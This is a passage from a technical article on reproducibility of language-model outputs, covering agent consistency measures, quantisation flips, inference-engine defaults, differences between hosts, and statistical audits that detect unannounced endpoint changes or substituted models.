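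Combinations of model and task with a more stable tool order succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. The correlation is modest (0.32), and vague requests probably account for part of it, since they made the agents' behaviour less consistent. Stable arguments showed no significant link with success. Many of the variations in arguments were harmless, such as "alice" for "Alice" in a search that ignores capitals. This result might not carry over to an invoice agent, whose arguments include the amount to pay.

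### Succeeding every time

A repeatable path is a means to repeated success, which several researchers measure directly. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. Suppose one agent always completes four of five tasks and never completes the fifth, while another completes each task on four of five runs. Both have an average success rate of 80%. Over those five runs, the first agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%, while the second agent's are 100% and zero.

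The first agent's failures are easier to manage because the company can send the fifth type of task to a person. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by whether an agent always, sometimes or never solves them, which an average score doesn't show.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 hosted models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the tasks covered web research and customer service. Their measure of consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. In the example above, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.36.

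Consistency was low for all 15 models and had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which gives some support to Khatchadourian and Franco's claim. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a problem in more ways, so their approach varies more between runs. They also found that reasoning models generally scored higher on overall reliability, which includes robustness and how well a model's confidence matches its results, as well as consistency. Reasoning may therefore make outcomes more dependable even if the wording varies more.

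Newer tests still show a gap between occasional and repeated success. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites results from CAR-bench, where leading agents succeeded on all three attempts less than half the time in the hardest category.

### Repeating a wrong answer

An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, as it would on any measure of repeatability alone. In the multiple-choice test by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, but its consistent answer was wrong on 18% of all questions. Mixtral's was wrong on 29%.

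For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian wrote 108 banking situations with explicit rules, such as those on expired offers or missing proof of identity. Two AI judges each ruled three times on every situation, choosing to allow the action, block it or send it for review. Jev, a service that picks from a fixed list of options, gave its most common verdict for a situation 99% of the time, but only 55% of its verdicts matched the rules. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash gave its most common verdict 93% of the time, and 83% of its verdicts matched the rules. Jev gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 46 situations, and DeepSeek did so in nine. Some of these errors were mild, because they confused blocking an action with sending it for review, and both stop it for the moment.

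A model can also look consistent because its decisions barely depend on the case. In the older runs in *DFAH-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" for 49 of 50 data errors, although the benchmark's labels were spread over three decisions.

Exact repeats also don't test how a model handles slightly different requests. With identical serving, a model may consistently give one answer for an invoice marked "payment due in 30 days" and a different one for an invoice marked "payable in 30 days". *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with slightly altered inputs at temperature zero. The share of distinct answers rose from 9% to 27% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the added variation in answers may have been harmless rewording.

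Rabanser and colleagues measured how rewording a task affects agents' success by having GPT-4o paraphrase each task five ways. Many agents did worse on the paraphrases, and the size of the drop varied widely between models. Most of the same agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats.

Text that an agent adds to its own context can have a similar effect. Khatchadourian showed Jev a request to grant a customer a referral after the offer had expired. When the request included the agent's own explanation for the action, Jev approved it in 18 of 20 trials. Without the explanation, Jev approved it once, though leaving the explanation out also made the request shorter.

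## Experiments that serve the same weights in different ways

The repeated-run tests mostly looked for variation within one serving setup. Other experiments keep the weights the same and change how a server runs them. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) changed one part of the serving setup at a time for two Cloudflare models that choose an answer from a fixed list of options. They ran the models in Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp, which are *inference engines*, the programs that load the weights and do the arithmetic. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions each change affected.

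| What changed | Clef-flash (9B) | Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart only, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart only, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart only, vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| Engine, from Transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, from Transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit (Q8_0), llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
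| 16-bit to 8-bit (FP8), vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit (Q4_K_M), llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit (NVFP4), vLLM | 139 | 136 |

A new engine changed fewer decisions than 8-bit quantisation did, although Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that it would change at least as many. All of these results come from two related models on one type of machine. The counts would probably be higher for models that write long answers.

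### Quantisation and flips

To store weights in 4 bits, the software divides them into small groups, gives each group a scale factor and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, the most that 4 bits can represent. In the Q4_K_M format, this cut Clef's file from 54 GB to 17 GB.

Developers usually judge a quantised model by its average accuracy, which can hide most of the change in its answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call an answer's change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a *flip*. In their tests of six quantisation methods, accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

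Clef shows the same pattern. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M version answered 1,000 differently from the 16-bit original. Of these answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another, for a net loss of six questions, or 0.02 percentage points. Some of the changes came from the engine, because the original ran in Transformers. Moving it to llama.cpp at 16 bits changed 156 answers.

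Rounding errors can fix about as many answers as they break. Dutta and colleagues explain that wrong answers change more easily because the gap between the model's top two options tends to be smaller when the model is wrong. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. On a question with four options, at least a third of the wrong answers that change typically become right. The two effects don't always cancel out, though. The NVFP4 version of Clef made 762 answers worse and 560 better, and lost 0.65 points of accuracy. That version also rounds the intermediate results of the calculation, which may be why it did worse than Q4_K_M despite the same nominal precision.

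A change in how a model is served can make a pipeline less reliable even when the model's overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose the invoice company tests a 16-bit model on 1,000 invoices, one from each supplier, and the model reads 900 correctly. The company adds a rule that sends invoices from the other 100 suppliers to a clerk. It then switches to a 4-bit version, which gets 40 of the 900 wrong and 40 of the 100 right. Accuracy is still 90%, but the 40 new errors are on invoices from suppliers the clerk doesn't check. Any that pass the automatic checks go into the ledger, while the clerk keeps checking invoices that the model now reads correctly.

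The effect is larger for jobs with several steps. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, 59% of five-step jobs succeed. If 4% of answers then go from right to wrong and another 4% go from wrong to right, the success rate is still 59%, but a fifth of the jobs that used to work now fail, and an equal number that used to fail now work.

Most of the changed answers were ones the original model was unsure about. The 16-bit Clef gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 17.7% of questions, and those questions accounted for 89% of the answers that the Q4_K_M version changed. Sending low-confidence answers to a person would therefore catch many of the new errors, but not all of them. The NVFP4 version changed 28 answers in which the original had at least 90% confidence.

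A 4-bit model can still be a good choice for a new project. The Q4_K_M version of Clef was about 1.45 points more accurate than the 16-bit Clef-flash, and its file was slightly smaller. Flips mainly cause problems for teams that have built their checks and prompts around one version and then switch to another.

### Engines and their default settings

Differences between engines can be far larger than in the Cloudflare tests. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models in five engines and compared the results with Transformers, using the same prompts, temperature zero and one request at a time. The largest gap was for a 7B reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1, which solved 78.5% of school maths problems in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Qwen3-30B's scores on the same problems were within 0.1 points of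 each other in all the engines.

Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of the 16.6-point gap. Ollama applied a *repetition penalty*, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. This suits arithmetic poorly because a worked solution has to repeat numbers. Turning the penalty off raised accuracy by 11.7 points. Ollama also added a token marking the beginning of the text, even though the researchers had told it not to change the prompt. Removing that token raised accuracy by 7.4 points in a separate test.

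Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected such defaults. For example, when two tokens had the same score, Transformers always picked the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, but the engine LMDeploy picked arbitrarily. No engine was best for every model and task. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to bypass its safety training also varied by 8.9 points between engines.

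Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, also found that default settings affect scores. They compared two ways of calling the same copy of a model in Hugging Face's software, one of which is a convenience wrapper around the other. With identical settings and no random sampling, every score matched. When each used its own defaults, 19 of 33 scores differed significantly. Specifying every setting in each request avoids many of these differences, but it doesn't prevent the changes that an engine makes to the prompt.

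*Prefix caching*, the reuse of stored computation when prompts begin with the same text, is a default that particularly affects agents. An agent sends its whole history again at every step, so nearly all of each prompt comes from the cache. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) ran 80 tool-use tasks on Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp with the cache on and off. The agent's output differed between the two settings in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with 4-bit weights. The main cause of the increase was the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for quantised weights, since running the 4-bit weights through 16-bit kernels reduced the figure to about the 16-bit level.

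With the cache off, repeated runs matched in every token and log probability, but with it on, an answer could depend on which requests the server had handled before, even on a private machine that served one request at a time. Patodiya found no net change in accuracy on single-question maths problems. Turning the cache off is expensive, however. Patodiya cites an evaluation in which caching cut the cost of long agent jobs by 41% to 80%.

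### Chat templates and tool calls

A *chat template* formats a conversation as a single text for the model. It marks where each message begins and who wrote it, and lists any tools the model can call. Models learn a particular template in training and may behave badly if the engine applies it wrongly.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case involving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The same model running in vLLM produced 218. The main reason was that vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to start its reply, so the model often just continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a format the template couldn't handle, which put stray code into the prompt. After the developers fixed the template, the number of valid calls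 rose to 1,007, with no change to the weights.

Engines also differ in whether they accept a tool request at all. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent equivalent requests to four engines. Ollama rejected them for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 because those models' templates didn't declare support for tools, although llama.cpp accepted them with the same weights. vLLM rejected them unless the operator had turned on tool calls at launch. SGLang accepted them but, by default, returned the tool call as ordinary text, which a program might not recognise as a call.

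The harness in this study recorded Ollama's refusals as replies in which the model did not use a tool. An analyst who read only those records would have scored both models at 0%, even though neither had run. Tang and Zheng warn that the list of models Ollama refuses can change between releases, so an upgrade could break a working agent or fix a broken one.

### Length limits and hardware

A model's *context window* is the number of tokens it can handle at once, including the prompt and the answer. Whoever runs the server can set a lower limit. To measure the effects, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and services, ran open-weight models on its own machines and compared hosts' results with these reference results. Some hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had limits that cut off long documents. Some hosts of another model, GLM-5.2, limited the length of answers so tightly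 that the model ran out of room before it finished reasoning. The strictest of these hosts scored half the reference score or less on hard science questions. A limit that works for one-page invoices could cut off a 60-page one.

The effect of hardware is harder to isolate, because the software often changes with it. Durner reports on his blog that gpt-oss-20b's results in security tests sometimes differed by 10 points or more between two setups, but the setups used different engines as well as different graphics cards. When Pape and colleagues repeated their tests on another type of NVIDIA card, the largest gap between engines was 17.2 points, close to the original 16.6, which suggests software was the main cause of those gaps. Patodiya reran one 4-bit model on another machine with the same type of card and a newer driver. All 80 tasks matched the earlier runs exactly, with and without the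 cache.

Switching to a different brand of GPU can also change the settings. On AMD hardware, the launch command generated by SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* guide stores the key-value cache, which holds data the model reuses from earlier tokens, at 8-bit precision by default. The guide says this slightly reduces accuracy and explains how to disable it.

### The same model at different hosts

A customer of a third-party host gets all of these choices together. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each host on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) recorded the median scores on 15 August and again five days later. The last column of the table, taken from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, shows each host's accuracy on tests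 of tool calls, science questions and long documents in late 2026, as a percentage of the reference.

| Host | AIME, 15 August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Percentage of reference, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

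Azure scored low because it ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft upgraded vLLM, and within days Azure matched the leaders. Willison found no explanation for Amazon's score at the time, but by late 2026 Amazon matched the reference. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed versions of open models, had the worst score in the first round, 36.7%.

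The 2026 tests differ from the AIME questions, so the last column doesn't show whether a host got better or worse. It does show that a host's good score in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it handles other work. On tool calls, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference, because they read and format the calls differently. Some also produced far less reasoning at the same requested setting. Hosts of newer models differ less. Artificial Analysis lists hosts of Kimi K3 at between 95% and 101% of the reference, and could not statistically distinguish most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro from the reference.

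Moonshot AI has been checking the hosts of its Kimi models since the K2 generation. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and measures how often the host's output matches that of Moonshot's own service on whether to call a tool, and what share of the calls have the required format. In November 2025, five of 12 outside hosts of one K2 version formatted every call correctly, while at four others more than a quarter of calls were invalid. Moonshot's own runs of vLLM and SGLang had similar error rates, so those four hosts were probably running standard open-source software without anything to enforce the format.

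A host can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Every tool call from Groq was valid, but it scored 69.5% for agreement on when to call a tool, below the pass mark of 80%. The mark is this low because sampling is random, so even Moonshot's own service averages only 84% when compared with itself. Moonshot has an interest in the result because it competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard. However, it has published the test program and half of the requests, so hosts and customers can run the check themselves.

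Moonshot AI later found that many complaints about poor Kimi results came from people using the wrong sampling settings. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in the model's reasoning mode. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of tests, including some that require long mathematical answers. Long answers can reveal faults in caching and quantisation that short ones miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

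### What to record for a pinned local model

To pin a local model, a team has to record everything that these experiments varied. The reference setups in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* are a useful guide. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, the company gives the type and number of GPUs, the exact revision of the weights, the precision, the vLLM version and its launch options. A team could keep a similar record:

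| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model files | A *hash* of every file, which is a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the file does |
| Quantisation | The exact format, who made the file, and the precision of the engine's cache |
| Engine | The version, all launch options, whether prefix caching is on, and the hash of the *container image*, a package holding the engine and its libraries |
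| Template | The full text, and the parsers that extract tool calls and reasoning from the output |
| Request settings | Temperature, top-p (which limits the choice to the likeliest tokens), repetition penalty, seed, reasoning effort, and limits on context and output |
| Machine | The model and number of GPUs, the driver version, and the version of CUDA (NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its cards) or its equivalent |

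Hashing only the weights would miss changes to the template, which can change separately. Moonshot made its main repair to Kimi K2 in a small settings file stored alongside the weights. Recording the engine's version number isn't enough either. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that Transformers used one of three implementations of one type of layer, depending on which other packages it could load, and that the version they used did not report which one it had used. A team should also keep its own copies of the files and the container image in case the originals disappear.

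Small differences can remain even with all of this fixed. When the researchers compared three runs of the 4-bit NVFP4 version of Clef, restarted with identical settings, pairs of runs differed on between 4 and 22 of the 2,400 decisions. A team can measure how much its own model varies by restarting it a few times and repeating the same test after each restart.

Pinning a version also preserves its faults. A team that had pinned the version of vLLM behind Azure's low score would have kept getting medium reasoning when it asked for high. The team might have tuned its prompts for medium reasoning, and upgrading vLLM would then have lengthened the model's reasoning and changed the model's answers.

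The team can delay many upgrades, but it can't delay security updates forever. The invoice company's server processes files from strangers, and attackers can exploit a known flaw in the software that reads them. Disconnecting the server from the internet reduces the risk but doesn't stop a malicious invoice from reaching it. Security changes can also alter behaviour. For security, vLLM passed only explicitly declared settings to a template and dropped any others without warning, which caused it to leave out Kimi K2's reply marker.

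Someone also has to write security fixes for the engine. Pape and colleagues surveyed 200 engines and hosting services in January 2026 and found that 44 had gone six months without an update to their main code. All but one of these were programs that users run themselves. A team that pins such a program may have to fix security flaws itself or move to another engine. Replacing a broken graphics card can also force a change if the new card needs a newer driver or engine. The company therefore needs staff who can rebuild the setup and test it before using it again. The provider does this work for customers of a hosted model.

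## Audits of live endpoints for unannounced changes

A team that runs a model on its own machines can check its files, but customers of a hosted model or a third-party host can only send requests and study the answers. Several research groups have audited live endpoints this way. Some check whether an endpoint matches the published weights, and others check whether it still behaves as it did earlier. Both checks require statistics, because identical requests can get different answers even when nothing has changed.

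### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the endpoint and one from a reference. The reference can be the published weights running on the auditor's own machine or the same endpoint at an earlier date. In the main version of the test, the auditor asks the model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text and collects about ten answers per fragment, each at most 50 tokens long, at a temperature of 1.

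The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The distance between sets A and B is then:

distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If the same model produced both sets, an answer in A resembles the answers in B about as much as it resembles the others in A, so the distance is close to zero, though chance keeps it from being exactly zero. To account for chance, the auditor runs a *permutation test*, repeatedly mixing the two sets, splitting them at random and recalculating the distance. If few random splits give a distance as large as the original, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

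In simulations, the test typically detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) 77% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, so the audit of live services treated either as a valid reference.

That audit took place in summer 2024 and covered 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from the published weights. All four of Perplexity's failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks AI and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Its answers were also less varied than the original's, so the cause may have been a setting rather than the weights. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that could alter answers.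 One of them, Together AI, disclosed quantisation but passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, but according to the paper, the company did not see the results before publication.

Each of these audits cost less than a dollar, but regular monitoring is expensive because every check needs many answers of up to 50 tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sending each of the 25 prompts once an hour would cost $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. The paper also describes an earlier project that ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

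### One letter in, one token out

The method that Chauvin and colleagues propose costs about a thousandth as much. It uses the log probabilities that some endpoints return with each token. An answer's first token is a single draw from the model's probabilities, whereas the log probabilities reveal up to 20 of those probabilities directly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Repeat this to build up one set of responses, then collect a second set later.
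2. Average each token's log probability over each set. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response, since the missing one can't be higher.
3. For each token, take the absolute difference between its two averages. The mean of these differences is the score.
4. Run a permutation test on the score.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first set and −0.6, −1.2 and −2.7 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.3, and their mean gives a score of about 0.13. If only two of 1,000 random splits score that high, the endpoint has probably changed.

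Averaging is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate from one request to the next, for the same reasons that answers do. The prompt can be meaningless because fine-tuning or quantising a model usually alters nearly all of its weights, which affects the output for almost any prompt. In tests of 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than the letter x.

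One request an hour comes to 8,760 a year, which would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They trained some a little further, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They then scored each method by how often it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one, where guessing would give 50%.

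| Method | Score | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 67.0% | $146 |

The gap between the first two rows is within the margin of error, so the main advantage of log probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower price. Log probability tracking could reliably detect a single step of further training on one conversation, or the loss of about one weight in a thousand. Model Equality Testing could reliably detect missing weights only when about half were gone. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. None of the 290 versions was quantised, so the results don't cover one of the changes that hosts are most likely to make.

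### Suspected changes at ten providers

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They tracked some endpoints for only part of that period, so the table gives the combined tracking time at each provider.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
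| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, partly because the companies serving them also accounted for about three quarters of the tracking time. Their endpoints averaged about 1.1 suspected changes a year, compared with 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Azure. The difference is probably real, but the raw counts make it look more certain than it is, because one change at a host can affect several endpoints at once. For example, two of the 37 were on free versions of endpoints whose paid versions also changed.

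OpenAI's record fits its promise not to change snapshots, but doesn't prove that the company kept that promise. If each of the 19 endpoints had changed an average of 0.43 times a year, or about eight changes a year in total, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none.

No provider confirmed a change. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to several of them in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

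With no confirmed changes to check against, Chauvin and colleagues set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it, and counted a change only if the score was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A score of 1.0 means that tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely. The single training step that the method could detect in the laboratory would probably score well below that. The method would also tend to miss changes introduced gradually over several weeks. Because each window covers a full day, it would tend to miss daily rhythms too, such as the one reported in a study of task scores. The 37 changes they counted are therefore best read as large, sudden shifts.

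### Prompts that put two tokens in a tie

When an endpoint returns no log probabilities, an auditor sees only the chosen tokens. Most prompts then rarely reveal small changes, because one token leads by so much that the model picks it both before and after the change. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for *border inputs*, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for most likely.

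The softmax formula shows why low temperatures make these prompts sensitive. Two tokens with equal logits are equally likely at any temperature. If an update raises one token's logit by 0.01, the split at a temperature of 1 moves from 50–50 to 50.25–49.75, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update makes that token about 22,000 times as likely as the other, and a handful of answers is enough.

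Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two tokens, their measure of how much each answer reveals about a small change reduces to:

signal-to-noise ratio (squared) = p(1 − p) × (δ / T)²

Here p is the probability of one of the two tokens, δ is the change in the gap between their logits, and T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if the tokens are tied, because p(1 − p) stays at 1/4. If one token is more likely, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero.

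Rounding often gives the top tokens exactly equal scores, and at temperature zero the output often switches between those tokens from run to run. To find prompts that produce such ties, called border inputs, the auditor sends many very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers differ. On most of the commercial endpoints tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. On a server with batch-invariant arithmetic, the search would fail unless the auditor raised the temperature slightly.

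In laboratory tests on nine small models, this method scored 0.9 on the same ranking measure and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks with five prompts. The best text-only alternative scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also used border inputs to monitor 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026. They counted a change only if an endpoint's answers stayed close to the original mix for at least four days and then stayed clearly different for at least four more. Eight endpoints met that standard, which is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study. The endpoints, dates and thresholds differed, so the two figures don't show that changes became more frequent.

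### The Together AI redirect

One of the eight changes has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Together AI describes this in its *Changelog* as a "same-lineage" upgrade with compatible behaviour, but Chauvin and colleagues call the replacement "entirely different".

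The redirect was announced, but a customer could easily have missed it because requests under the old name still worked. Together AI's *Deprecations* page sets a three-day notice period for such upgrades, and customers who want the original model can run it on a rented dedicated endpoint. On the same page, the company advises developers replacing a retired model to test first, because "replacement models rarely behave identically."

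Together AI stopped serving Ministral 3 14B, the model the redirect pointed to, on its shared service on 25 February, less than four weeks after the redirect began. The company still listed the redirect as active in November 2026.

From 17 December 2025, Together AI answered requests for DeepSeek-V3 with V3-0324, and on 23 January it redirected requests for V3-0324 to V3.1. The border-input monitor also detected changes to V3-0324 at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that those hosts may have made a similar swap, but neither has confirmed it.

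### What a detected change means

These monitors can show that an endpoint's answers have changed, but not why. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare case in which the provider explained the cause. The paper's Stability Monitor sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent the content of a text), and compares them with an earlier set. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

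In controlled tests, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, a different engine and 8-bit quantisation at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

Some endpoints vary so much that a single date of change is not very informative. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra detected a change, while checks of Moonshot AI's own endpoint detected none. Leshin and colleagues note that a provider may spread requests over machines with different hardware or software, which would make an endpoint appear to change constantly. A pipeline can still work well on such an endpoint. In Artificial Analysis's tests of a different model, gpt-oss-120b, DeepInfra was among the most accurate hosts.

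Other detected changes are cosmetic. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the *tokeniser*, the software that converts between text and tokens.

Gao and colleagues compared pairs of Llama endpoints and reference versions on a set of programming problems to measure how closely changes in text track changes in accuracy. The distance between two sets of answers accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some pairs gave very different answers but were about equally accurate, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways. The invoice company could therefore get an alarm after a change that doesn't affect how well the model reads totals. It could also lose accuracy on one supplier's invoices after a shift too small to trigger an alarm.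 A monitor is most useful as a cheap way to tell when the company should rerun its own tests.

### Models that are hard to monitor

The two cheapest methods are least useful on the strongest closed models. When Chauvin and colleagues tested all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter in 2025, 710 responded, and only 164 returned log probabilities. These included xAI's models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, but GPT-6 Astra returns none. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11 providers in March 2025 and found that four, including Anthropic and Amazon, returned no log probabilities.

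Border inputs work best at a temperature of zero or close to it, which developers can't set on models such as GPT-6 Astra. Reasoning models are also a problem if the provider hides the reasoning, because an auditor can't see the first token the model produced and has to pay for the hidden text before any visible answer appears. The border-input method failed on both gpt-oss models at Amazon for this reason. The 53 monitored endpoints were also cheap, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens, so the eight changes provide little evidence about the leading models.

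Providers can also make monitoring harder without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter suddenly had to allow at least 16 tokens of output, which made one-token checks impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

For the leading closed models, outsiders mostly have to compare larger samples of text over time, as Gao and colleagues did. This method doesn't need log probabilities or a special temperature, but it costs more and is less sensitive to small changes.

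### Detecting a substituted model

Some audits look for *model substitution*, in which a provider serves a different model from the one it advertises. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this from changes within what the provider considers the same model. Methods for identifying models combine many answers to average out the variation that drift audits try to measure. These methods work well when the models are clearly different. One of them, LLMmap, uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy.

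Cai and colleagues tested harder cases, in which a provider cuts costs with a model very similar to the advertised one and may try to hide it:

- **Quantised copies.** Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style guessed right about 50% of the time when they had to separate a model's output from that of its 8-bit version, which is no better than chance.
- **Questions about identity.** Models could often name their family and maker, but not their size or precision. A system prompt could make many of them claim to be Llama.
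- **Mixed traffic.** Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy. On smaller models, it caught the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from it, a much weaker result than Gao and colleagues had reported.
- **Recognised tests.** A provider could detect well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

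Comparing answers word for word doesn't reliably show whether a hosted model has changed. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature zero and ran the same models locally, and the outputs never matched exactly. Log probabilities gave a stronger signal, but they also varied with hardware and software. To use them, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model.

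An honest host can also fail such a test, because its temperature, default system prompt or other settings may differ from the auditor's. Different settings tend to shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for those outliers, and in the company's tests it detected low rates of substitution with few requests.

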